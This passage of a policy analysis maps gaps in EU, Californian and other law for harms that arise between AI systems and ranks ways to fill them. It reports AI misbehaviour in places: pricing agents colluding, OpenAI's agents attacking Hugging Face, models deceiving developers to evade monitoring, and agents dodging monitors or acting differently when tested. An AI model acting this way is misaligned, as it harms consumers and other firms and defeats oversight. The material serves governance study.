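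The Omnibus could make cases slightly easier to compare. When the same company or group makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the provider will report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to a national authority. Reports about critical infrastructure and some systems provided by financial institutions will go to national authorities first. National authorities must tell the Commission about every serious incident, so all the reports should reach the Commission, but someone there would still have to compare them.

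### The EU's rules for the largest models

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties apply however customers use the model, which avoids the problem with Annex III. They have applied since August 2025, and the National Law Review notes that the Omnibus didn't delay them.

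Article 55 requires the developers of these models to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act defines serious incidents only for AI systems, so the details for models are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties.

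Signatories must always assess four named risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

They must also look for other systemic risks. The code lists colluding with other AI systems, and miscoordination or conflict with them, among the tendencies that may make a model risky. But developers only have to consider these tendencies when looking for risks. A developer must always assess whether its model could help someone carry out a major cyberattack, but it needn't assess price collusion separately unless it concludes that the collusion could have a significant effect on the EU as a whole.

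The code's incident rules are broader than Article 73 because they cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's internal parameters, as well as the Act's four kinds of harm. A developer must send its first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in such a breach. The deadline is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

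The developer must report harm that its model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly, even if another company's model also contributed. Under the code, developers should also look for incidents in sources such as news reports and make it easy for customers and others to report them. This helps developers detect incidents, but they may still know little about what their customers' agents do, especially when those agents deal with somebody else's agents.

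Another gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Agents built on these unreleased models can attack another company as easily as agents built on released ones.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

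- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

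A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

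The single-incident limit matters most for harm that accumulates. If agents caused 40 separate accidents that each destroyed $30 million of property, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single accident would come close to the threshold. A crash in share prices wouldn't count either, however large, because the law excludes lost share value from property damage.

The law deals better with shared causes. The test is whether the frontier model contributed materially to the harm, so a harm can count even if other companies' systems also contributed. The law excludes harm caused in combination with other software only if the frontier model's own contribution wasn't material. California's main gap is therefore the threshold, and an incident that passed it wouldn't be excluded merely because two developers' models were involved.

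The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report. The shorter deadline should produce faster warnings, but the act doesn't cover a much wider range of harms. Illinois's SB 315 is aimed at the developers of the largest models, so it too would exclude the simpler programs that many shops and petrol stations use.

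Legislators set the thresholds high because they were worried about catastrophes and wanted to avoid burdening an industry for every mistake its customers' software makes. Those are good reasons for a law about catastrophes, but the high thresholds leave ordinary harm between AI systems to other laws.

### Three events under these laws

The following events are invented, though each resembles something that has already happened in a market or an experiment.

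In the first, competing petrol chains use pricing programs that learn to keep prices 3 cents a litre above the competitive level. Drivers buy 20 billion litres a year, so they overpay by €600 million. In the second, one developer's agents break into another company and copy its passwords, much as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Nobody is hurt, but the clean-up costs $5 million.

The third involves two haulage firms whose agents run on models from different developers. The agents compete for the same loading slots and lock each other out of a shared booking system for two days, during which €3 million of fresh food spoils.

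| Event | AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027) | EU rules for the largest models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-price rise | Not reportable: scope gap | Not reportable: scope gap | Not reportable: scope gap |
| Agent attack on another firm | Probably not reportable: scope gap | Probably reportable within five days; scope gap if the model is unreleased | Usually not reportable: threshold gap |
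| Conflict between two developers' agents | Probably not reportable: scope gap | Probably reportable by each developer, but with a detection gap | Usually not reportable: threshold gap |

None of these laws covers the fuel case, because ordinary pricing software is neither high-risk nor a large general-purpose model. Using a large language model to set the prices would bring the case partly within their scope, but the conduct still wouldn't be covered, because overcharging isn't among the harms in the European rules or the types of conduct in California's law. Drivers would have lost more than $1 billion after two years, but not through property damage or in a single incident.

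The European rules are clearly stronger for the attack. California's would apply only if the agents had also deceived their developer in the way the law describes, or had caused injuries or enormous losses. One advantage of the American laws is that they don't depend on whether the developer has released the model, so a developer whose unreleased agents had tricked its monitoring before the attack could owe a report in California but not in Europe.

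The conflict over loading slots is the hardest case to investigate. Spoiled food is property that can no longer be used, so the loss could well be serious enough for the European rules to apply, and the lockouts might also count as cybersecurity breaches. But each developer would have records only of its own model and would have to learn from its customer what had happened. Each could truthfully report that its agent had responded to interference from an unknown program, and neither would have to find out whose program it was.

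## How would a gap analysis be carried out?

An analyst would list specific harmful events, test each one against every rule that might apply, and record which condition wasn't met whenever a rule didn't apply. Testing against one body of law isn't enough. For example, AI laws don't cover the invented petrol chains whose software keeps prices 3 cents a litre too high, but that would matter little if competition law stopped them. The analyst also has to estimate how much harm remains under all the rules combined, and find out whether lawmakers meant to leave it unregulated.

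### The steps

1. List concrete scenarios. Each should state who runs the systems, what they told them to do, what happened, how long it lasted and who lost what.
2. Write each rule as a trigger. Separate the firms it covers, the conduct, the threshold, the causal link and the person who has to notice, and add the date from which the rule applies.
3. Test every scenario against every trigger. Check every condition, even after one has failed.
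4. Name each gap as one of scope, conduct, threshold, attribution or detection.
5. Estimate the harm that no rule prevents, stops or compensates.
6. Check whether lawmakers left the gap on purpose, and whether their reason still holds.
7. Rank the gaps.

A scenario needs enough detail to show which rules apply to it. The operator of the slow booking website, for example, might have to report if the site counted as an online marketplace but not if it counted as a cloud service. An analyst who had written only "a booking website" couldn't say whether there was a gap.

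It also helps to record what the people involved would have known at the time, because a duty that applies only after someone has compared two companies' logs is of little use in the first week if nobody has compared them yet. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten AI incidents, nine of them from a public database. It examined whether its proposed rules would have called for an international response, which rule would have done so, and what evidence was available at different points.

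### Five scenarios and five bodies of law

The invented petrol chains, hauliers and doctors' appointments return here, joined by two cases modelled on the simulations of traders and heads of state.

- Fuel pricing: competing petrol chains' programs learn to keep prices 3 cents a litre above the competitive level.
- Trading collusion: two funds' programs learn to trade less aggressively, and both earn more at other investors' expense.
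- Agent conflict: two haulage firms' agents lock each other out of a shared booking system for two days, and €3 million of fresh food spoils.
- Exhausted service: thousands of AI assistants reserve every doctor's appointment in a city and cancel most of them late, while the booking site works normally.
- Crisis advice: two hostile governments each consult an AI adviser, and each adviser keeps recommending a stronger response to the other side's last move.

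In the table, a dash means that the rules serve a different purpose and wouldn't apply.

| Scenario | Competition | Financial | Cybersecurity | AI | Military |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel pricing | Conduct gap | — | — | Scope gap | — |
| Trading collusion | Conduct gap | Conduct gap and detection gap | — | Scope gap | — |
| Agent conflict | — | — | May apply in the EU, with a detection gap | Probably applies in the EU, with a detection gap; threshold gap in California and New York | — |
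| Exhausted service | — | — | Conduct gap | Scope gap for most assistants; attribution gap for the largest models | — |
| Crisis advice | — | — | — | Scope gap | Scope gap in the American directive; voluntary pledges apply |

A gap in one body of law is harmless if another covers the event, so the strongest candidates for a regulatory gap are the rows where no law applies. The agent conflict is the weakest candidate by that standard, because some rules may apply to it. Those rules only impose reporting duties, however, so an authority would learn about the spoiled food but nobody would have to pay for it.

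The food's owner might well still be able to sue one of the hauliers under contract law or negligence, which the table leaves out. An analyst who leaves out a column can easily find a gap that doesn't exist, especially if they are a specialist who knows only one or two of the fields. Adding consumer protection law wouldn't help the drivers, though, because the petrol stations displayed the prices they charged.

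### Changing one fact at a time

An analyst can check a verdict by changing one fact and testing the scenario again. Gomez and colleagues did something similar with variants of their ten incidents. In the five scenarios here, small changes make a large legal difference:

- If the petrol chains' managers had agreed to let their programs match prices, competition law would apply.
- If one of the trading programs had also placed orders that misled other traders, the EU's rules on manipulation would probably cover those orders.
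- If the hauliers' agents had run on models that were still in development, the EU's rules for the largest models might no longer apply.
- If the assistants had also made the booking site very slow, its operator might have had to report an incident.
- If one of the AI advisers could choose and attack targets by itself, the American directive on autonomous weapons could apply.

Few of these changes would much affect the harm to victims. Drivers pay the same 3 cents whether or not the managers spoke. If a change alters the legal answer but not the harm, the rule depends on something else.

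The reverse test is to raise the overcharge from 3 cents to 10. The drivers' losses would more than triple, but there would still be no agreement. The fuel case therefore has a conduct gap in competition law, which a lawmaker could not close by lowering a financial threshold.

### How much the drivers lose

An extra 3 cents a litre on 20 billion litres of fuel comes to €600 million a year. If there are 40 million drivers, each loses an average of €15. Someone who fills a 50-litre tank ten times a year pays an extra €1.50 each time, which hardly anyone would notice or complain about.

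The next table treats the whole year's €600 million overcharge as one event and compares it with thresholds in existing rules. It assumes even sales through the year and a fuel price of €1.70 a litre.

| Threshold | Would the overcharge pass it? | Why the rule still wouldn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| DORA: a cost of €100,000 | Yes, in about 90 minutes | It covers financial firms and counts their own losses |
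| DORA: 100,000 clients affected | Yes, 400 times over | It covers financial firms |
| NIS2 rule for repeated incidents at some digital businesses: losses of €500,000 at most | Yes, in just over seven hours | Nothing compromised a computer system, and the drivers bore the loss |
| California's SB 53: $1 billion in property damage | Only in the second year | Overpaying isn't property damage, and there is no single incident |
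| Draft AI Act guidance: damage above 5% of the purchase price | No, because 3 cents is under 2% of the price | Overpaying isn't damage to property |

The overcharge would easily pass the thresholds in the European cybersecurity rules, so it falls outside them for a reason other than size. The draft AI Act guidance instead sets its threshold as a percentage of the price. Each driver overpays by less than 2%, so the overcharge would stay below that threshold however many drivers were affected.

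The 3-cent figure is the hardest to establish. Nobody can observe what the price would have been under competition, so an economist would have to estimate it, perhaps by comparing towns where the chains use such software with towns where they don't. If the true figure is 1 cent, drivers lose €200 million, and if it is 5 cents, they lose €1 billion. Even at 1 cent, the total passes the same European thresholds within a day.

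People may also disagree about what to count. Most of the €600 million goes from drivers to petrol chains, so it isn't lost to the country. Suppose the higher price makes drivers buy 100 million fewer litres. If we ignore fuel tax, a standard estimate of the value lost on those litres is half of 3 cents times 100 million, or €1.5 million. An economist who cares only about total wealth would rank the case by that figure, while a consumer agency would use the €600 million. The larger number seems right for this purpose, since competition law exists partly to stop sellers from taking such money, but the analyst should say which one the ranking uses.

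What matters for the fifth step is the part that nobody can undo. Gomez and colleagues give a formula for the lasting cost of an incident:

lasting cost = (C × N × D) + Cᵣ

C is the cost to each victim, N is the number of victims, and D is the share of the harm that nobody can reverse, from 0 to 1. Cᵣ is the cost of getting things working again. In the fuel case, C is €15 and N is 40 million. If drivers get nothing back, D is 1 and the first part, C × N × D, comes to €600 million. A court-ordered refund of €150 million from the chains would lower D to 0.75 and the figure to €450 million. Because D is rarely known early, the team recommends starting with the worst plausible value and lowering it as evidence comes in.

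If a British or German market inquiry ended the overcharge after two years but brought no refunds, the uncovered harm would stop at €1.2 billion instead of growing indefinitely.

### When should an incident trigger an international response?

Gomez and colleagues, most of whom belong to an AI governance taskforce at the organisation Arcadia Impact, wrote their paper to answer this question. They looked for criteria in fields that already coordinate responses to emergencies or collect warnings of them:

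- Public health: governments answer four questions about an outbreak and must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if at least two answers are yes. Four diseases, including smallpox, are always notifiable, and nobody has to confirm the cause first.
- Disaster relief: agencies decide whether to mobilise fully by considering scale, urgency, complexity, capacity and the risk of failure.
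- Nuclear safety: a government must give notice of an accident if radiation could cross a border, however mild the effects are at home.
- Finance: besides DORA's rule on repeated incidents, the team looked at how banking regulators identify in advance which banks could endanger the whole system, partly by how closely they are connected to others.
- Cybersecurity: EU countries coordinate when an incident significantly affects at least two of them or is too much for one to handle.
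- Aviation and industrial safety: both fields collect reports of near misses. Air accident investigators don't assign blame, which makes people more willing to report.

The team turned these ideas into a flowchart with eight criteria. If AI helped cause an incident, the flowchart leads to an international response in any of these cases:

- A model has given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone has stolen a dangerous model's parameters and nobody has confirmed containment, or a developer can't confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system.
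- The harm reaches level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale, in at least one category such as physical harm or financial loss.
- There is confirmed harm in at least two countries, or harm is spreading across borders and either can't be reversed or needs action abroad to contain it.
- Irreversible harm in one country has consequences for others.

A near miss that would have reached level 4 triggers an alert if the same failure could affect other developers' systems or other countries. The team also wants assessors to combine related incidents. The flowchart allows about 30 days between incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model, 60 days if the systems have similar uses or users, and 90 days if different models independently show the same behaviour.

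Gomez and colleagues argue that existing frameworks catch AI incidents only when they cause a kind of disruption the frameworks already cover. In their view, algorithmic collusion, cooperation failures and emergent escalation fit none of the established criteria and can do significant harm without disrupting any infrastructure. The matrix supports this for the fuel, trading and appointments cases. But the claim is too broad, because trading halts already deal with one form of emergent escalation, as they recognise. They also call these harms unique to AI, although Britain's cement producers coordinated their behaviour without it. None of the ten test incidents involved algorithmic collusion, so this part of the paper relies on argument and other people's research.

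These criteria would cover the fuel case better than existing AI law does. They recognise financial loss as a category of harm and don't require a malfunction. An assessor could combine the chains' behaviour because different programs had learned to do the same thing. A loss of €15 is minor, but a loss of €600 million might well count as severe.

The flowchart would call for an international response if the chains overcharged drivers in two countries, however small the total, because its test for confirmed harm in two countries sets no minimum amount. That seems a mistake, since many small faults in popular software would meet that test.

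The larger difficulty is that the flowchart applies only after somebody has detected an incident. The team expects most reports to come from the developers of general-purpose models and from incident databases, and neither source is likely to reveal a 3-cent overcharge on petrol. Judging whether several companies' systems are behaving alike would also require a central body with data from all of them.

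The team had difficulty combining incidents in its own tests. In one case, xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. In one passage, the team puts each image at level 2 or 3 and all of them together at level 4 or 5. Elsewhere, it reports that the case didn't reach level 4 in any category and led to a response only because the harm had crossed borders. National authorities will probably reach both answers too, since the scale's own designers did.

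The treatment of military cases is similarly confusing. The proposed criteria exclude no field, but the team discarded an incident involving Israel's reported use of AI to select targets, citing a military exclusion. The incident would otherwise probably have scored 5, the highest level. The team suggests that such cases might be referred to another body, which would at least leave a record. The crisis scenario could go ahead under the written criteria, but assessors who followed the test would discard it.

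Unlike most incidents, collusion also has no clear beginning or end. For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend doing what financial firms do about fraud, which is to establish a normal level of losses and respond when losses rise too far above it. This could catch a sudden jump in petrol margins but would probably miss a rise spread over three years. If the programs had learned to collude before monitoring began, the normal level would already include the overcharge.

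### Deliberate gaps and the ranking

To find out whether a gap is deliberate, an analyst can look for exclusions in the law's text, explanations in its preamble, and amendments that legislators considered and rejected. The gap in the crisis scenario is easy to classify as deliberate, because the AI Act expressly excludes military systems. The fuel case is harder. Courts have deliberately tolerated tacit collusion because they lacked a workable remedy, but an analyst should ask whether that is still a good reason when programs set the prices.

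The EU's examples of manipulation describe orders that people place, not orders that they refrain from placing, which suggests that the drafters didn't have in mind trading programs that hold back. The gap in the appointments case also looks accidental. Legislators wrote cybersecurity rules to protect computer systems, not to decide whether patients should have to compete with software for doctors' appointments.

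A simple way to rank gaps is to multiply the harm that existing rules don't cover by its probability, but this works badly for rare disasters. If a war would cost €6 trillion and AI advisers add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting it, the expected cost is €600 million a year, the same as the fuel overcharge. Nobody can tell whether the true probability is ten times higher or lower, so the crisis scenario could rank first or last. It is more honest to list such cases separately, with a note on how bad they could get.

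Of the other four, fuel pricing probably ranks first. The potential loss is large, some evidence comes from real petrol stations, and nothing in the matrix applies. The exhausted service comes next, because it needs no technical advance beyond assistants that can make bookings, and it can delay medical care. Trading collusion might do more harm than either, but the evidence comes from simulations and outsiders lack the data to check it, so it makes sense to collect data before writing a new ban. The agent conflict comes last because the EU's reporting rules probably cover it and the food's owner may have someone to sue.

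An analyst who gives more weight to money than to health could reasonably rank trading collusion second. The steps still require such judgements, but they show where two analysts disagree.

### How governments have reviewed existing law

Official reviews of whether existing law can cope with AI have mostly worked differently. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, starts from the features of AI. It discusses the legal problems that might arise from autonomy, causation, the mental element that some laws require, liability, opacity, human oversight and training data. It also considers whether AI systems should have legal personality. The Commission's chair, Sir Peter Fraser, said the aim was to raise awareness and encourage discussion "as a step towards future law reform, where it is required". The paper made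 no proposals for reform, as Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reported.

Starting from features works well for finding problems that recur across many laws. For example, if software has no mental state, every rule that requires intent may have a conduct gap. It works less well for scope and threshold gaps, which depend on the wording of particular statutes. None of the paper's headings concerns harm that several systems cause together.

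The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) started from a single statute. The department published a discussion paper in October 2024, gave people four weeks to respond, held two roundtables and compared Australian law with that of the EU, Britain and Singapore. It examined product safety, misleading conduct, unfair contracts and the guarantees buyers receive, as well as who is liable and how buyers can get a remedy.

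The review concluded that the law's broad principles generally suit AI products. It found that clearer definitions of "goods" and "manufacturer" could help, and that some defences might need technical changes where a manufacturer still controls a product after selling it. It found no need to give the regulator new powers because of AI.

That is reasonable evidence that existing law is enough, at least where a company sells somebody a faulty or misleading AI product. A ban on misleading conduct applies whatever technology misled the buyer, and it needs no list of high-risk uses. A broad principle can therefore cover events its drafters didn't foresee, which a rule with a narrow trigger usually can't.

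But the review didn't test the harms in the matrix. Financial products and the fundamental principles of consumer law were outside its scope, and Australia's competition rules are in a different part of the same Act. A few of the people consulted feared gaps. Their concerns included psychological harm, personalised advertising and the use of creative work, but none was about systems reacting to one another. Most others opposed extending consumer law to harms that other laws regulate. Consultation is also a poor way to learn about collusion, because drivers who don't know they are overpaying won't report it to the Treasury.

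Reviewing one law at a time can miss a gap even if every review is right. A consumer law review can correctly treat high petrol prices as a matter for competition law, and a competition review can correctly find that there was no agreement. Australia also reviewed the use of AI in health settings and classrooms, according to the Australian Treasury, but separate reviews can still leave gaps between them. In a statement on the consumer law review, the Australian Treasury (2025) said the government would keep reviewing that law as agentic AI develops, which would be a good opportunity to test cases with more than one agent.

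### What the method can miss

A gap analysis covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of, so its list will never be complete. The people who designed America's first trading halts didn't plan for anything like the Flash Crash, and OpenAI says it didn't foresee its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Experiments and simulations can suggest scenarios that haven't happened yet, and changing one fact of a scenario at a time can reveal others.

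Relying on databases of past incidents makes the problem worse. Gomez and colleagues note that these databases depend heavily on news reports, mostly in English, and therefore cover sensational events more than gradual ones. They may also record thousands of similar harms either as one serious incident or as thousands of minor ones. An analyst who took every scenario from such a database would probably include deepfakes and chatbots but omit the effect of pricing algorithms on petrol prices.

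Another limit is that nobody knows exactly how far a rule reaches until a court decides. American courts, for example, have split over shared pricing software. An expert quoted in the Law Gazette said of proving causation in AI cases that "absolute certainty might await the outcome of cases". He still considered the liability gap more theoretical than real, because in practice somebody has decided to use the AI and can be held responsible. His argument is persuasive for the two hauliers. It doesn't help drivers, who can easily find out which companies set the prices but can't point to a rule those companies broke.

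The uncertainty adds up across a row. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure of each of the three verdicts on trading collusion. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three verdicts are correct is about 51%, so there is almost an even chance that at least one of the rules does apply. The real figure is probably higher than 51%, because a judge who reads one law narrowly may read the others narrowly too. Even so, the claim that no rule applies is less certain than any single verdict. Each cell should carry a date and a level of confidence, and the analyst should revise it when a court rules or a legislature changes the law.

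## What could fill the gaps, and at what cost?

No single measure would fill all the gaps. Lawsuits already help some people whose health or property AI systems have damaged, but they rarely help people who have only lost money. Better reporting, tracing and monitoring would help authorities discover harms that arise between AI systems, but wouldn't make tacit collusion unlawful. In an experiment with AI agents in a simulated market, a written ban on collusion had almost no effect, while automatic fines greatly reduced it.

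### What victims can recover in court

Private liability lets victims sue without relying on a regulator. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, analyses an agent's actions under product liability, contract, and the rules on agency and vicarious liability, which can make one person answer for what another does. It treats parts of the law as unsettled in the EU, the United States and India. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), in an article for AI Frontiers, argue that existing law can hold people accountable for their agents without making the agents legal persons. They warn that legal personhood, a form of which Argentina's congress is considering, could let owners shift liability onto an agent.

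Causation is hard to prove when many agents contribute to the harm. In the earlier case of ten agents that overload a service, each firm can say its agent made no difference. Courts have sometimes relaxed the usual test. The drug DES was linked to cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it during pregnancy. The daughters often couldn't prove which company had made the pills, so in 1980 California's Supreme Court let them claim damages from the makers in proportion to market share.

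A court could similarly divide the cost of an overload according to each firm's share of the requests. But the DES makers had all sold the same dangerous drug, whereas each of the ten agents would have been harmless alone. The victim would still have to show that sending an ordinary number of requests was careless.

Victims also have difficulty recovering money they lost without any injury or damage to property. In *Spartan Steel*, an English case from 1972, builders carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks. The steelworks recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but nothing for the metal it couldn't process while the power was off. Judges feared that one careless act could otherwise lead to claims from everybody who lost business in a power cut. American and German courts generally follow similar rules, while French courts are more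 generous.

In the hauliers' conflict, the owner of the €3 million of spoiled food might therefore have a claim, but shops that lost sales because of empty shelves probably wouldn't. Drivers who overpaid for petrol are in a worse position, because charging a high price isn't a legal wrong unless the chains broke competition law.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive won't help those drivers either, because it doesn't compensate people for overpaying. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, the loss of private data, and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for business. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so victims must prove that a defect harmed them but needn't prove carelessness. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

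Within those limits, the directive suits harm between systems quite well. Suppose a heating controller and another company's energy-saving agent keep overriding each other on a freezing night, until the boiler shuts down and the pipes burst. A court deciding whether either product was defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If both were defective, the homeowner can claim the whole loss from either maker. If the technical evidence makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the homeowner has shown to be likely.

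The hauliers' food was business property, so its owner would have to rely on contract or national negligence law. The European Commission proposed another directive that would have made causation easier to prove in negligence claims about AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

### Why insurers are pulling back

Winning a claim is of little use if the defendant can't pay, and some insurers no longer want to cover AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that American insurers including Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

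Harms between systems are particularly hard to insure because many claims can arrive at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of causing a €1 million loss. If the losses are independent, their insurer can expect about ten a year and will almost never see more than 25. If all 1,000 firms use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of losing €1 billion. The average cost is €10 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs access to €1 billion.

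Excluding AI from coverage is a sensible response to that risk, but it also removes a useful check on the companies that use AI. An insurer that covered pricing software might require a maximum price, which would have stopped the two booksellers on Amazon long before the price reached $23.7 million.

### Reporting near misses and harm that adds up

Most other proposals try to find problems before anyone needs to sue. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a September 2026 memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls for action in five areas:

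- identifying agents, so that people can trace what they do
- evaluating how agents behave with other systems
- monitoring them continuously, with automatic ways to contain trouble
- reporting incidents before they grow into wider failures
- encouraging good conduct through liability, insurance and public purchasing

These areas match the attribution and detection gaps well. It is less clear who should do the work. Eight days after the memo, the programme for the Cooperative AI Foundation's online seminar *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) still listed that question for discussion.

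Incident reporting has the longest record in other fields. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares it across nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The paper recommends collecting reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. In a hospital study it cites, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A duty to report only major harm would have missed nearly all of these incidents. A near miss between AI systems might be two hauliers' agents locking each other out for ten minutes before an employee notices.

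America's Aviation Safety Reporting System is the usual model for such schemes, and has received over two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it, which reassures pilots because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone, with some exceptions. But when NASA began running a similar scheme for railways, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since developers compete intensely and are already reluctant to share technical information.

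Voluntary reporting suits collusion even less. A pilot who reports a near miss may be preventing a crash that would kill him, but firms profit from collusion.

Compulsory reporting can work better, provided the rule is clear. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023), which found 10.1% fewer complaints of identity theft where companies had to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Closing that loophole reduced complaints about breaches by 13.1%. An exemption for software that "works as intended" could be an equally large loophole for pricing programs.

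Even a good near-miss rule depends on someone recognising an event, which is difficult when harm builds up slowly. The pesticide industry deals with scattered harm by taking reports from many kinds of people, including farm workers, doctors and poison control centres. Information about the doctors' appointments would also be scattered between patients, surgeries and the booking site. Patients would probably complain to the surgery. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers reported product problems to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and to a government agency only 10% of the time.

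Regular statistics would suit this kind of harm better than incident reports. The booking site could publish the share of appointments cancelled on the last day, and nobody would have to decide when an incident had begun. Hadfield and colleagues similarly propose that AI developers publish quarterly "model deployment cards" covering how people use the models and how agents behave inside the company, including any attempts to collude. Developers already have most of the data, so the cards should be fairly cheap to produce. But developers can count only the attempts they recognise, and they may miss agents that settle on high prices without discussing them.

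### Tracing agents across companies

Hadfield and colleagues also describe an agent identifier designed at an August 2026 workshop of 25 experts. The owner would register the agent with an independent registry, which would link it to a legally responsible person or company. Like a car's number plate, the identifier wouldn't reveal the owner's name to other people, but the registry could trace the owner if the agent caused harm.

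Businesses could ask for more information when more is at stake. A shop might sell a £20 kettle to any registered agent, but before accepting a £20,000 order it might ask whom the agent represents and how much it may spend. The registry would also record which model the agent uses.

The main drawbacks of a registry are to privacy and convenience, because it would hold sensitive records and people might have to keep proving that they aren't agents. Copying is a technical problem, since one agent can become a thousand within seconds. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* adds that a developer could alter 1% of a model and present it as a new one with a clean record. Attaching the record to the responsible company would prevent much of this, though owners could still set up new companies.

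According to Hadfield and colleagues, the scheme needs no new law or agency because industry could begin with existing technical standards. That would keep costs low, but the people behind the most dangerous agents have the least reason to register them. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, use ship tracking as a model. International rules require large ships to carry tracking equipment, but crews trying to evade sanctions still switch it off. A voluntary scheme for agents would need major platforms to turn away unregistered agents, and it would not stop agents that break in.

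An identifier also can't show what happened between two agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that firms on a shared platform digitally sign the records of their own agents' actions and keep them in a log that nobody can secretly alter. The signature stops a firm from changing its account later, but it doesn't prove that the account is true. The hauliers' logs could show whose agent locked the other out first, but an investigator would still have to decide whether that agent started the conflict or was reacting to an innocent delay.

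### Monitoring and halting a whole market

Some patterns are visible only to someone who can observe many firms at once. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace look for prices that move together and bids that reinforce one another, and that sellers be required to share the necessary data. Electricity regulators and public purchasing authorities already screen bids this way. But *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* warns that agents with similar training may act alike without coordinating, and that in a new market nobody knows what normal competition looks like. Agents may also learn to avoid the patterns a monitor looks for, so the paper recommends some random audits.

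Monitoring could even make collusion easier. A marketplace that collected each seller's costs and sales would hold much the same confidential data that made RealPage's software controversial, and if it also took a percentage of every sale, it could profit from higher prices. A public authority would be a safer place for the data, but it should be careful about what it publishes, because companies can use public information to coordinate prices. Competition authorities already know this risk. In a container-shipping case, the European Commission made companies stop announcing price rises they were considering.

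Sudden surges need a faster response than an audit. Reid and colleagues imagine an insurance market in which one company cuts its price slightly and a huge number of customers' agents switch to it. The company raises its price in response, so the agents all move to the next insurer, and the cycle repeats. A compulsory delay before each switch would slow this down. If the delay wasn't enough, the marketplace could pause trading, as stock exchanges do.

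For shared resources, Reid and colleagues want the conditions for an automatic halt to be secret, so that agents can't stay just below the limit. That risk is real, but secrecy would also prevent businesses from planning for a halt or, if they lost access, checking that the rules were followed. Traders can do both because stock exchanges publish their thresholds.

### Testing agents together

Because one company can't examine its rivals' agents, Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces make joint testing a condition of taking part. Joint testing could help because, in Lee's experiment, Gemini and Claude sellers colluded more with each other than either did with copies of itself. Firms that compared pricing software directly might break competition law, so an independent body would have to run the tests.

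Thorough testing would also be expensive. A marketplace with 20 different pricing agents contains 4,845 possible groups of four. Running each group 20 times, as Lee did, would take 96,900 simulations. Whenever one seller updated its software, 969 groups would need retesting. A tester could run a random sample instead, but might miss the few combinations that collude.

Agents may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Reid and colleagues suggest varying what an agent is told about monitoring, and nothing else, then checking whether its behaviour changes. Even so, joint tests are better suited to finding obvious conflicts before deployment than to certifying that a group of agents will never collude.

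### Do written rules change what agents do?

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with enforcement. In its simulated market, language models ran two firms that could each make the same two products. The firms chose how much to produce, and prices fell as total output rose (Cournot competition). They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm making a different product.

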